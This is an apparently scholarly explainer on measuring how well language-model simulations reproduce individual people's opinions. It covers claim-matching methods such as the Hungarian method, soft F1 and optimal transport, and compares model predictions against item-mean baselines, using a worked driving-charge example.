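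Training a model to distinguish stance can make it worse at matching topic. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. With the best untrained model, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Training cut this to 2%. But on another set of arguments, training raised the share that took the requested side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. A more varied training set reduced this side effect in the stronger models. Adding a reranker, a second model that processes the claim and the argument together, lowered the untrained model's wrong-side share only from 39.7% to 38.5%.

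Even a model trained to find contradictions may not work well on opinions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity*, trained embeddings to find documents that refute a given text. When Blair and colleagues tested a version of these embeddings on real participants' preferences, it was right 57.2% of the time, slightly less often than an ordinary embedding model.

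### Semantic similarity rating

The best results for embeddings come from a method that compares several similarity scores instead of interpreting one alone. In *semantic similarity rating*, a language model answers a survey question in free text as a simulated person. An embedding model then compares the answer with five reference statements, one for each point on a rating scale, such as "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" for 1. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, convert the five similarities into probabilities by subtracting the lowest from each and dividing the results by their sum.

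Suppose an answer's similarities to the five statements are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58. Dividing each by the total would give every rating a probability between 18% and 22%, which barely distinguishes them. Subtracting the lowest similarity, 0.50, from each first leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. The probabilities are then 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, and the average rating is about 4.

Subtracting the lowest score works because the reference statements share a topic and much of their wording, which adds a similar amount to all five scores. The subtraction removes most of that amount, and the small differences that remain depend more on the position the answer takes.

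Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. They used GPT-4o to simulate consumers and compared three ways of getting ratings of how likely those consumers were to buy each product. The distribution score in the table is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of human and simulated ratings. The ranking score is the correlation between human and simulated average ratings, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

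| Method | Match with the distribution of ratings | Match with the ranking of products |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a number directly | 0.26 | 80% |
| The model writes an answer, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| Semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% |

The model nearly always chose 3 when it gave a number directly, while most people chose 4 or 5. Letting the model answer in words first removed much of that error, and scoring those words with embeddings removed more.

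The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method might do worse on new ones. The distribution of ratings was also easy to match because the products' average ratings were all close to 4. When the researchers withheld all demographic details from Gemini 2.0 Flash, its distribution score was even higher, at 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 92% to 50%. Without a persona, the simulated consumers liked nearly everything, so their ratings resembled the human ones but were a poor guide to which products people preferred.

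These are results for groups, where errors in individual ratings can cancel out. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested the method on individual answers. One answer began "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need", and its similarities to the five reference statements ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. Across 69 test answers, the method gave exactly the expected rating for 65% to 67% with one embedding model and 77% with another. Claude gave the expected rating for 87% and GPT-4o for 83%.

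Vera Pichardo's case for embeddings depends on their independence from the language model, which may repeat its own errors when it rates its own answers. In a further experiment, the language model's rating errors varied only a quarter as much as the embedding method's. Vera Pichardo treats this as a sign of bias, but an accurate rater would also produce smaller errors. GPT-4o showed nearly the same pattern when it rated text that Claude had written, so the effect did not come from a model rating its own work.

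The wording of the reference statements had the largest effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 29 percentage points higher with everyday sentences than with formal survey language, and it ranged from 33% to 90% across kinds of question.

A researcher could adapt the method to individual claims by scoring S1 against both R2 and a reversed R2, "Residents of the centre should not be exempt", to see which is closer. The researcher would have to write a reversal of every stated claim, and Vera Pichardo's results suggest that the wording of each reversal could affect the answer.

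## How to pair two sets of claims

A similarity score compares two claims, but the person who commented on the driving charge made three, and the simulation produced four. To score the whole simulation, a researcher has to decide which simulated claim to compare with which stated one. Joining each set into a single text and comparing the texts avoids this decision, but *ActReview* (2026), a paper on computer-generated peer reviews, points out that a model could then score higher by writing extra claims or lower by putting the right claims in a different order.

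Suppose a scorer gives the twelve possible pairs these invented scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| | S1: everyone should pay, residents included | S2: drivers cause congestion and should bear its cost | S3: revenue should fund public services | S4: the charge will hurt shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: driving in should cost money | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| R2: residents should be exempt | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
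| R3: the money should go to buses | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The simplest approach, greedy matching, is to take the highest score in the table, remove both claims, and repeat. This pairs R1 with S1 (0.90), then R3 with S3 (0.60), and leaves R2 with S2 (0.30), for a total of 1.80. Pairing R1 with S2 and R2 with S1 instead lowers R1's score by 0.10 but raises R2's by 0.55. The total rises to 2.25, the highest that any one-to-one pairing of these claims can reach.

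### The Hungarian method

Finding the pairing with the highest total is called the assignment problem. In *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem*, Kuhn (1955) described it using n people and n jobs, with a rating for each person at each job. Each person gets a different job, and the goal is to make the sum of the ratings for those assignments as high as possible. Stated and simulated claims can take the place of people and jobs. If one set is smaller, a researcher can add dummy claims to it that score 0 with every claim in the other set.

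There are only 24 ways to pair each of three stated claims with a different one of four simulated claims, few enough to check by hand. With 12 claims in each list, about the number that Yao's extractors found in a single response, there are 479,001,600 ways.

Kuhn's method finds the best pairing without checking every one. It gives each claim a number, called its allotment, so that the allotments of any two claims that could be paired add up to at least their score. Kuhn calls such a set of allotments an adequate budget. A pairing uses each claim at most once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all the allotments. A pairing whose total equals that sum therefore has the highest possible total. The method keeps reducing the sum until it equals the total of some pairing.

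With a dummy fourth row of zeros, the driving-charge table takes five steps:

1. Each stated claim starts with its highest score as its allotment: 0.90 for R1, 0.85 for R2, 0.60 for R3 and 0 for the dummy. The simulated claims start at 0. The budget is 2.35.
2. Mark every pair whose allotments add up to exactly its score. These are R1 with S1, R2 with S1, R3 with S3, and the dummy with anything.
3. Match as many claims as possible using only marked pairs. R1 and R2 both need S1, so one of them is left over.
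4. Lower the allotments of R1 and R2, and raise that of S1, by the same amount until a new pair qualifies. This happens at 0.10, when R1's allotment falls to 0.80, its score with S2. Two allotments have fallen by 0.10 and one has risen by 0.10, so the budget is now 2.25.
5. Match again. R1 takes S2, R2 takes S1, R3 takes S3 and the dummy takes S4. The scores total 2.25, which equals the budget, so the pairing is optimal.

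Larger tables usually need several rounds of steps 2 to 4. Step 3 also needs its own procedure, because an early match may block a better one. Kuhn uses a transfer, which moves one or more matched claims to new partners to free a partner for an unmatched claim. When no transfer makes room for another pair, the matching is as large as the marked pairs allow. Kuhn named the method after two Hungarian mathematicians, Kőnig and Egerváry, whose earlier work contained its main ideas.

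Munkres (1957), in *Algorithms for the Assignment and Transportation Problems*, gave a variant of the method and an upper limit on the work it requires:

maximum number of operations = (11n³ + 12n² + 31n) ÷ 6

An operation is a simple step such as scanning one row or column. For two lists of 12 claims, the limit is 3,518 operations, which a computer completes almost instantly. Bertsekas (1981) gives the running time of the Hungarian method as proportional to the cube of n, so doubling the length of both lists multiplies the work by about eight.

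Filling in the table takes far more computation than solving it. Two lists of 12 claims make 144 pairs, and an LLM judge has to read every one. In a study comparing feedback on student essays, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues used scoring guidelines of almost 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The judge would have had to reread these guidelines for every pair if each were sent separately, so they sent 50 pairs per request. The judge's agreement with human scores stayed about the same.

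### Soft precision and soft recall

The total of 2.25 means little by itself, because longer lists can reach higher totals. Dividing it by the size of each set gives two scores:

soft precision = total matched similarity ÷ number of simulated claims

soft recall = total matched similarity ÷ number of stated claims

In the example, soft precision is 2.25 ÷ 4, or 0.56, and soft recall is 2.25 ÷ 3, or 0.75. Soft precision falls when the simulation adds claims the person didn't make, and soft recall falls when it misses claims the person did make. If a perfect match scores 4 instead of 1, as on the scale Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues used, both divisors must be four times as large.

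The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × soft precision × soft recall ÷ (soft precision + soft recall)

This gives 0.64. F1 simplifies to twice the total divided by the number of claims in both sets together, here 4.50 ÷ 7. The total cannot exceed the size of the smaller set, so with three stated and four simulated claims, F1 cannot exceed 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. If a person makes one claim and the simulation makes four, the limit is 0.40, even if one of the four is exactly what the person said. In the drone survey, people's replies and model-written ones typically differed this much in their number of claims.

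An empty set needs a special rule. *Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 1 if both sets are empty and 0 if only one is. If the extractor discards someone's "I can't decide" and leaves their set empty, a simulation of that person scores 0 if it makes any claim, however cautious.

### When the best pairing contains a contradiction

The optimal pairing in the example is seriously flawed because it matches R2 with S1, which contradicts R2. Their score of 0.85 is the largest single contribution to the total. The greedy method happened to avoid this pair. The Hungarian method includes it because it maximizes the total score regardless of what the scores measure, so any similarity score that is high for opposites will produce wrong pairs.

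One remedy is to set the score of a contradictory pair to 0 before matching. *PulseBench-Tab* (2026), a test of how well software reads tables, does something similar when comparing links between neighbouring cells. A link to the cell on the right scores 0 against a link to the cell below, however similar the text. Setting the score of the pair R2 and S1 to 0 lowers the best total for the driving charge to 1.80 and F1 to 0.51.

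Giving the stance only part of the score would be too lenient. *STAR-OPD* (Sun, Ma and Yu, 2026), which extracts opinions from product reviews, gives a pair a third of a point each for matching on the product or part, the aspect of it and the sentiment. Praise and criticism of the same feature would still score two thirds. That may be reasonable for training an extractor, but on the driving charge it would give substantial credit for the opposite of the person's view.

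A person or a model still has to identify the contradictions. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, had language models sort pairs of claims from Wikipedia biographies into aligned, contradicted and unrelated. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, correctly labeled at least 98% of the contradicted pairs and 98% of the unrelated ones. The contradictions were clear because the researchers had created them by changing a detail such as a date or a place. Opinions can conflict less openly. Someone who believes "The charge should be as simple as possible" might well oppose an exemption for residents, even though the claim doesn't mention them.

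*FactReview* (2026), a system that checks claims in scientific papers, has a stricter rule for pairing claims. It uses similarity only to find candidates, then checks whether both claims state the same proposition under the same conditions. It rejects a pair if one claim is narrower and its extra conditions could change whether the other is true. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, 96.4% of the accepted matches were correct, and the system had found 94.1% of the true matches. Under this rule, the broader S3 might not match R3 either.

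Even after the contradiction is set to 0, the example has two problems. R2 now pairs with S2, which is not about residents, and still scores 0.30. S1 pairs with R1 and scores 0.90 because it matches on drivers paying, although the rest of S1 is wrong about the person. FactReview splits compound claims before matching, which would help here because "drivers should pay" could then match R1, leaving "residents should pay" unmatched.

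A score of 0 also does not distinguish a contradiction from an omission, so a researcher would still need to report the contradiction penalty (1/3 in this example) alongside it.

### Counting matches above a threshold

If a pair has to reach a minimum score to count, the 0.30 for R2 and S2 drops out. Each pair that reaches the minimum counts as one full match. With a threshold of 0.5, the original table gives three matches, so precision is 3 ÷ 4, recall is 3 ÷ 3 and F1 is 0.86, the highest value possible for sets of these sizes. Removing the contradiction leaves two matches and lowers F1 to 0.57. This is a larger drop than without a threshold, because a false match now counts in full.

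The result depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the pair of R3 and S3 no longer counts, so F1 is 0.57 if the contradictory pair is counted as a match and 0.29 if it isn't. *PaperTrail* (2026), which extracts claims from scientific text, requires a cosine similarity above 0.9, and no pair in the example would pass.

Song and colleagues show how much the strictness of matching can affect scores on real text. They had models translate long Wikipedia biographies into English, extracted the claims from each translation, and compared them with claims taken from the original. For one model's translations from French, F1 was 93.8% when partial matches counted and 45.5% when only exact matches did. Most of the content had evidently survived, but often at a different level of specificity.

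The choice of threshold may not change which of two simulations scores better. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues scored 74 combinations of model and prompt with soft F1, and again with each of four thresholds, and the order was the same every time. But the threshold does change any statement about how good a simulation is, such as "it recovered 80% of what the person said".

### Letting a claim match more than once

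One-to-one matching can be unfair when a single claim really does correspond to two. Chochlakis and colleagues object that it has to discard one of two equally close items, even if both are reasonable. Their method lets every claim take its best match, whether or not another claim has already used it:

precision = average, over the simulated claims, of each one's highest score with any stated claim

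recall = average, over the stated claims, of each one's highest score with any simulated claim

They designed it for labels such as emotions, where "anger" and "disgust" overlap. *Neural Keyphrase Generation* (2023) uses the same formulas to compare sets of key phrases. In the driving example, S1 can now match both R1 and R2. Precision is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, which is 0.65. Recall is the average of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, which is 0.78. F1 is 0.71.

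Optimal transport instead allows a claim to be split between several partners. Each set has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its claims, so each of the three stated claims has a weight of 1/3 and each of the four simulated ones has 1/4. The method moves all the weight from the stated claims to the simulated ones in the way that gives the highest average similarity.

The underlying mathematics is the transportation problem, which Munkres explains with ships that have to move from one set of positions to another at the lowest total cost. Suppose each stated claim is a port with four ships, and each simulated claim is a port with room for three. In the best plan, R1 sends three ships to S2, R2 sends three to S1, and R3 sends three to S3. Each has one ship left over, and all three leftover ships have to go to S4. The score is:

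(3 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 12 = 0.61

Another option keeps one-to-one matching but pads the smaller set with zeros and divides the total by the size of the larger set. The score here is 2.25 ÷ 4, or 0.56. This method always gives the lower of soft precision and soft recall.

| Method | Score with the contradiction at 0.85 | Score with the contradiction at 0 |
|---|---|---|
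| One-to-one, soft F1 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| One-to-one with a threshold of 0.5, F1 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| One-to-one, padded to the larger set | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Best match with reuse, F1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Optimal transport | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The same claims with the same similarity scores can therefore get an overall score anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86. Removing the contradiction changes the score least under optimal transport and best match with reuse. With reuse, S1 still matches R1, so it contributes as much to precision as before.

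### Broad claims, repetition and extra claims

Suppose a person makes two claims, that nurses should be exempt from the charge and that care workers should be exempt. The simulation makes one claim, that health and care staff should be exempt, which scores 0.80 with each of the person's claims. One-to-one matching can use the simulation's claim only once, so soft recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, F1 is 0.67, and padding to the larger set gives 0.40. Best match with reuse and optimal transport both give 0.80, because they can match the simulation's claim to both of the person's claims.

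The last two methods seem fairer in this case, because the simulation got both exemptions right. But they give the same 0.80 when the person makes one claim and the simulation states it twice in different words, and they would still give 0.80 if the simulation stated it ten times. One-to-one matching would give a soft precision of 0.08 for the ten statements, which better reflects that the simulation made only one distinct claim.

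As a compromise, Song and colleagues let a claim match several others but divide its credit. A simulated claim that covers two stated ones earns half a point of precision, while both stated claims count as recovered. When two simulated claims repeat one stated claim, both count as correct, but the stated claim earns only half a point of recall. With 0.80 counted as a match, F1 is 0.67 in both cases. Splitting both sets of claims equally finely before matching would make the problem rarer whichever method is used.

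The methods also differ in how they treat extra claims unrelated to the person's. Suppose a simulation reproduces all three stated claims exactly and adds three that score 0 with everything. Soft F1 is 0.67, with or without reuse. Padding and optimal transport both give 0.50, because half of the simulated claims have no real counterpart. Optimal transport still has to send some weight to them, as it did to S4. An "unbalanced" version can leave some weight unmoved, but Chochlakis and colleagues note that it needs several additional settings, and the researcher would have to justify each one.

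Some scores ignore extra claims. *OODEval* (2026), a test of software designs, divides the matched total by the size of the reference set alone, so missing items lower the score but extra ones don't. The simulation with three irrelevant claims would get a perfect 1. This score would be a poor choice for simulated opinions, since a model could list every common view about road pricing and be sure of including the person's. *ActReview* averages similarity over matched pairs only, which has the same weakness. However, it counts unmatched claims separately and reports how many claims the model produced.

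One-to-one matching is probably the best default for comparing a simulation with a person, if both sets of claims have been split in the same way and contradictory pairs score 0. It gives no credit for repetition, and readers can check each match. It can be unfair to broad claims, but these cases are easy to find among the stated claims left unmatched. Reports should include soft precision, soft recall, and the number of claims on each side, because a single F1 score doesn't show whether a simulation said too much or missed what the person said.

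### The effect of list length

Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, show how strongly the number of claims can affect a score. Annotators and language models each read reader comments on online news articles and listed the factual claims that seemed worth checking in each comment. The researchers scored every pair of claims with an LLM judge, padded the smaller list with zeros, applied the Hungarian method, and reported a score from 0 to 100.

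Two annotators independently listed the claims in each of 120 comments, and their lists agreed with a score of only 47.7. One annotator had misunderstood parts of the task, and leaving that person out raised the score to 51.8. The models scored between 44.7 and 49.0 against the annotators. These scores overstate how close the models came to human agreement, because the researchers compared each model with both annotators and kept the higher score for each comment.

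Much of the human disagreement may have been about how many claims to list. The lists averaged about three claims, and two annotators' lists for the same comment differed in length by about two. If one annotator lists two claims and the other lists the same two plus two more, padding limits their score to 50, even though they agree on every claim they both included.

In a second set of 60 comments, one researcher had listed the correct claims, and the models tried the task with and without being told how many there were:

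| Model | Average surplus of claims when not told | Score when not told | Score when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.23 | 41.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.65 | 43.4 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 45.3 | 51.0 |

Knowing the number raised two of the scores by more than 20 points and moved GPT-4o mini from first place to last. It had led mainly because it wrote fewer surplus claims. Human judges who chose between the models' lists supported the new order. When the models knew the number, GPT-4o mini received 20 votes, compared with 53 for Sonnet and 51 for GPT-4.1.

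A rough calculation suggests that list length explains nearly all of Sonnet's improvement. The correct lists averaged 2.17 claims, and Sonnet's averaged 3.40 when it wasn't given the number. If its claims were just as good, dividing the total by 3.40 instead of 2.17 would lower its score from 66.9 to about 43, close to the actual 41.3. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation predicts a larger fall than the one observed.

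These models are old, and newer ones may judge the number better. But even human annotators reading the same text, with the claims in front of them, agreed on only about half by this measure. A simulation has to produce the claims without seeing the text, so a score of 50 against one person's list would be much better than it sounds.

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues found a similar effect in feedback on essays. They first checked their matching score against an expert's judgment. For each of 20 paragraphs, they chose three pieces of model-written feedback with soft F1 scores near 0, 0.5 and 1, and a writing expert ranked the three by quality against the instructor's own feedback. Across the 60 texts, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the expert's ranking. This is encouraging, but the three scores for each paragraph were far apart, so the test was easy and doesn't show that a simulation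 scoring 0.35 is better than one scoring 0.30.

None of the 74 combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.4. Those that produced more separate points tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.84 between the number of points and F1. For example, when GPT-5.1 was prompted for the single most important point about each paragraph, it produced 3,892 points in total, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. Without that limit, it produced 17,739 points, and precision fell to 0.09 while recall rose only to 0.29.

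Precision fell partly because every additional point increases the denominator. The small rise in recall is more informative. GPT-5.1 made more than four times as many points and still missed most of what the instructors had said, so brevity was not the main reason for its low recall. The study did not prompt the models to imitate a particular instructor, and more information about the instructor might have helped.

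For simulated claims, these results mean that a comparison of two personas or two models should use the same number of claims for each. Otherwise the one that writes fewer claims may score higher even if its claims are no closer to the person's views. One way to equalize the number is to tell every model how many claims the person made, but that information wouldn't be available in a real simulation. Asking for a fixed number, such as three claims for everyone, avoids this problem.

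### Claims without a match

All these scores count an unmatched claim such as S4 against the simulation, even though the claim may be true of the person, who just didn't mention shops.

*PaperTrail* has a milder version of this problem. Its extractor divides scientific text more finely than the reference lists do, so some of its valid claims match nothing in them. The paper therefore describes its precision as a likely underestimate and treats recall as the more realistic measure. The same reasoning applies more strongly to people, because a short comment covers someone's opinions much less completely than a reference list covers a text. Low soft recall shows that the simulation missed things the person really said, but soft precision may be low only because the person said little.

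A researcher can find out which by showing the person the unmatched claims, and the matched ones are worth showing too. Suppose the person who commented on the driving charge sees all four simulated claims, accepts S2, S3 and S4, and rejects S1. Three of the four are right, so precision is 0.75. Matching with a threshold of 0.5 also gave a precision of 0.75, but it counted S1 as right and S4 as wrong. The two errors cancel out, so a researcher who compared only the precision figures would conclude that the matching had worked perfectly.

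## Whether a high score shows knowledge of the person

Even if the matching is perfect, a high score may mean either that the model has worked out what this resident thinks or that the resident shares most other residents' views. A list containing "Traffic in the centre is bad" and "The buses should run more often" would match many comments in almost any town, and a model could write it without a persona.

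Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they tested how well people judge one another. Cronbach's *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* separates several kinds of accuracy that are mixed together in a single score for predicting another person's answers. Two of these are stereotype accuracy, which comes from knowing how people answer on average, and differential accuracy, which comes from knowing where a particular person departs from that average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models and measures how much of the models' success comes from each source.

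### The parts of an answer

Suppose a town's residents rate three statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), then rate them again a month later. These are the answers of three residents:

| Resident | Charge drivers | Exempt residents | Spend the money on buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35, then 45 | 85, then 65 | 75, then 85 |
| Ben | 90, then 70 | 35, then 45 | 55, then 65 |
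| Cara | 55, then 65 | 30, then 40 | 80, then 60 |
| Average of all residents, both times | 60 | 50 | 70 |

The item-mean baseline predicts that everyone will give the average human answer to each question (the item mean). Its predictions differ from these three residents' first answers by an average of 18 points, for an accuracy of 82%. The residents' own second answers differ from their first by an average of 13 points, for an accuracy of 87%. Dividing the baseline's accuracy by the residents' own gives a normalized accuracy of 0.95, although the baseline uses no information about Ana, Ben or Cara.

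A correlation across questions can be just as misleading. Cara's first answers are 55, 30 and 80, and the item means are 60, 50 and 70. The means rise and fall in exact proportion to her answers, so the baseline's correlation with them is 1, even though it gets every answer wrong.

Subtracting the item mean from an answer leaves the individual deviation. Ana's deviations were −25, +35 and +5 the first time and −15, +15 and +15 the second. Each deviation combines a stable signal that recurs with noise that changes, caused by things like a passing mood or a misread question. Averaging her two sets of deviations gives −20, +25 and +10 as an estimate of her stable signal.

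Those three numbers average +5, so Ana agrees with statements slightly more than other residents do, whatever the statement. Ahn and colleagues call this the person signal. Subtracting it leaves the person-by-item signal of −25, +20 and +5, which contains her views on these particular questions: she dislikes the charge and wants residents exempt. Her first answers then break down as follows:

| Part of the answer | Charge drivers | Exempt residents | Spend the money on buses |
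|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Person signal | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Person-by-item signal | −25 | +20 | +5 |
| Noise | −5 | +10 | −5 |
| Ana's first answer | 35 | 85 | 75 |

Two answers per question are too few to reliably separate signal from noise for one person, so Ahn and colleagues estimate how much each varies across tens of thousands of person-question pairs.

### Predicting the average answer for everyone

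To find out whether a model can tell people apart, they subtract the human item mean from both the real and the predicted answers, then compute:

variance explained = (correlation between real and predicted deviations)²

A simulation that predicted the item mean for everyone would get no credit on this measure, however accurate it was. But the measure is lenient about the size of deviations from the mean, because predicted deviations can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be much too small.

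Ahn and colleagues applied it to predictions for four datasets. The first two are Twin-2K-500 and a later set of studies that drew on the same pool of participants. The third is an American election survey with the GPT-3 predictions from the first silicon samples. The fourth is a collection of 210 social science experiments. Other researchers had trained a model on 170 of them and held back 40 for testing.

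| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Variance in individual deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Later studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 held-back experiments, Qwen2.5-14B with extra training | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The baseline was more accurate than the model in all four, even though it uses no information about each person and the model uses some. Explaining 5.3% of the variance reduces the typical error by only about 3%, even if the predictions are perfectly scaled. The models also misjudge the item means, by an average of 11.5 points out of 100 in Twin-2K-500 and 8.6 in the later studies, which adds more error than the persona removes.

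The baseline has an advantage because it uses other participants' answers to the same question, which the models in these tests mostly did not have. A council that hasn't asked anyone about a driving charge has no item means, so it could not use the baseline in place of a simulation. The comparison still matters because a model can reach 75% accuracy even if its predictions reflect very little about the individuals.

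Few studies have made this comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support the use of simulated respondents. Only six of them compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of those six reported an item-mean baseline.

### How much the models missed

No model can predict noise, so explaining 100% of the variance is impossible. If people answer twice, researchers can estimate how much is possible:

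retest ceiling = stable variance ÷ (stable variance + noise variance)

This ceiling equals the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions, because the two sets of deviations share only the stable part. In Twin-2K-500, where people answered about four weeks apart, the ceiling was 61.2%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 5.3%, about 9% of the ceiling, so most of what it missed was stable opinion or behaviour that a better predictor could have captured.

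Of those 61.2 percentage points, 54.8 were person-by-item signal and 6.4 were person signal. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. They didn't recover all of it because they also contain noise, so a model with enough information could in principle recover more.

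GPT-4.1 explained little of the variance in people's answers in the later studies, but its predictions did reflect real information about individuals from their personas. Ahn and colleagues ran a shuffle test 10,000 times, scoring each person's real answers against the predictions for someone else. The variance explained fell from 4.44% to an average of 0.002%, and never exceeded 0.036%.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that predictions shuffled among people would match the population just as well. A model can also distinguish people well but have poor accuracy, for example if it ranks them correctly but every prediction is 20 points too high.

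### What the personas contained

A model may miss a person's views because the persona has no relevant information, or because the model doesn't use it. For comparison, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that limits the weight on any one variable. They used other participants' data to estimate how the records behind the personas relate to answers on each question. The regression explained 15.35% of the variance in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the later studies, compared with the models' 5.28% and 4.44%. The records evidently contained more relevant information than the models used, though the regression had the large advantage of being fitted to other people's answers.

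In the later studies, giving GPT-4.1 more information about the person raised the share of variance it explained from 0.10% with no persona to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full survey record. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained less with full personas, between 2.19% and 3.44%. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which could do better.

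Fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, made the simulations look more human but predict individuals less well. In the later studies, it raised the spread of the predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance. In Twin-2K-500, that signal fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points. A researcher who checked only the spread would have judged the training a success.

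In the collection of 210 experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance on the studies it had trained on but only 0.73% on held-out studies. GPT-4o mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.77% on the held-out studies. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned things about particular questions that did not carry over to new ones.

Results also varied widely between kinds of question. On ten questions about participants' own support for policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered person-by-item signal worth 13.4% of the variance, roughly a quarter of the signal available. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4%, less than a hundredth of the signal available. A persona that includes someone's party and ideology helps much more in predicting their view of a tax than their response to a gamble. In the election survey, GPT-3 similarly explained 21% of the variance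 in people's ideology and 19% in their party identification, but only 0.05% in their patriotism.

This is fairly encouraging for simulated claims, which are more like policy opinions than gambles. But participants' earlier answers to the same ten policy questions recovered 38.8%, nearly three times as much as the model. The model may do worse on a local issue that doesn't divide people by party. Barrie and Cerina found that simulated opinions follow too closely from a few demographic traits. A model that works this way will predict poorly for people like Ana, whose view of a driving charge may depend more on where she works than on how she votes.

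### Rereading normalized accuracy

Toubia and colleagues reported that their twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own retest. That figure is correct, but guessing the average answer to each item for everyone scores higher. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the test, the twins score 89.0% and this item-mean baseline scores 92.6%.

A more informative calculation starts from the baseline instead of zero:

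share of the gap closed = (simulation's accuracy − baseline's accuracy) ÷ (retest accuracy − baseline's accuracy)

For the twins, this is (72.65 − 75.56) ÷ (81.63 − 75.56), or −0.48. The negative value means the twins did worse than the baseline.

The results are much better in the interview study by Park and colleagues, where the equivalent baseline is always guessing the most common answer. Given both interviews and survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 closed (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 0.67, of the gap. Given demographics alone, it closed only 0.05.

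Using a newer model explains part of this success. With the same information, GPT-4o closed 0.45 of the gap. That is still far better than the twins did, probably in large part because the interviews had touched on many of the answers the model later had to predict, whereas most of the twins' test questions had little to do with anything in their personas. Ahn and colleagues' results show that a normalized accuracy of 0.88 is no evidence that a simulation has beaten the average answer, though they do not show that simulations can never do so.

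### Telling people apart

Correlating real and simulated answers across people, separately for each question, avoids most of the problem, because guessing each question's average answer can't raise the correlation. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for the later studies with Twin-2K-500 participants, which covered 164 outcomes in areas such as privacy, hiring algorithms and misinformation.

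| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation without any persona is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

Adding the full survey record to demographics left accuracy almost unchanged but raised the correlation by about a third. This can happen because accuracy depends only on how far each prediction is from the person's answer. Suppose two residents rate the driving charge 2 and 4 out of 7. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions shows which resident likes the charge more.

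A correlation of 0.197 is still low, and Peng and colleagues found even lower correlations on political outcomes than on others. This complicates the encouraging result for policy questions in Twin-2K-500. The later studies asked different questions, including unfamiliar ones such as how to judge people who donate to both parties, but given the conflicting results, we can't assume that simulations predict political opinions well in general.

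Other studies have found similarly weak results. In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) had GPT-4o simulate 177 people on 91 psychological measures, from attitudes to personality traits. The average correlation across people was between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the persona. Adding scores on five standard personality traits to the demographics made the simulated answers vary much more, but only modestly improved how well they told people apart. For Wang and colleagues' twins, the median correlation was 0.028.

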